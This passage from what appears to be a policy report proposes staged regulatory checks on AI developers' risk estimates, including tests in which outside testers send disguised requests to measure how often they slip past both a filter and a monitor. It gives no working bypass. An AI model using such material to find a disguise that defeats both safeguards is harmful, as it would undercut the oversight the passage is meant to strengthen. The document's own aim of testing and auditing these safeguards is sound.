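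The regulator could test whether the list of scenarios is reasonably complete by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 scenarios are 60% of a total of about 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are missing. If they had only ten in common, the estimated total would be 120, and they would have found only half. A fair pass mark would be 90% of the estimated total. Both teams will tend to think of the obvious scenarios, which makes the list look more complete than it is, so the regulator should also check whether later incidents matched scenarios on the list.

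The second stage would add shared data and peer review. Developers would adopt common definitions of an attempt, a failure and undetected help, and send their measurements to a body that could pool them confidentially. Government testers, universities and independent evaluators could supply most of the reviewers. Reviewers should not come only from rival developers, who would have commercial reasons to be harsh and would see sensitive information.

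At this stage, testers could check the models' predictions. A developer might claim that its filter misses 2% of disguised requests and that its monitoring independently misses 20% of those. About four out of 1,000 such requests should then get past both. If 12 did, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a true average of four would produce 12 or more in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The likely explanation would be a disguise that defeats both safeguards. Developers would be ready for the third stage once their predictions had held up in several such tests by outsiders and auditors had found no important safeguard change that took more than 30 days to appear in the model.

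In the third stage, the regulator would rate each finding twice, once qualitatively and once by estimated risk. Different staff would assign the two ratings without seeing each other's results, and only the qualitative rating would have consequences for the company.

The main test would be whether two independent teams, working from the same evidence, put the same past findings in the same band. How often they agree depends on how accurate they are. Assume that the bands are ten times as wide as each other, that the findings are spread evenly across them, and that the teams' errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

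| Each team's estimate is within this factor of the truth, nine times out of ten | Findings placed in the same band |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 79% |
| 5 | About 54% |
| 10 | About 42% |

With 30 past findings, a pass mark of 21 would work fairly well. Teams accurate to within a factor of two would pass about 90% of the time, and teams accurate to within a factor of five only about 6% of the time. The findings must include many serious ones, because if 90% belonged in the lowest band, two teams that rated them at random in those proportions would still agree more than 80% of the time.

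This test is demanding, and nuclear analysts might not always pass it, given the gaps David Lochbaum found between the NRC's estimates and those of licensees. The regulator should therefore also measure how often two teams agree when they use only the qualitative criteria. If the teams agree no more often with numbers than without them, the numbers are not yet making the ratings more consistent.

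The two teams may agree and still be wrong, because both may have borrowed the same mistaken assumption, so the tests with disguised requests should continue. The regulator should also vary the most doubtful inputs, such as the number of attackers, and see whether the rating changes. If the rating moves by two bands when those inputs vary within a plausible range, the estimate should not affect that finding.

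Once the ratings had passed the tests, inspectors could weigh estimated risk alongside the evidence they already used. If a developer then introduced a new kind of system and the predictions started to fail, the regulator should be equally willing to return that developer's findings to qualitative ratings until the risk models had passed the tests again.
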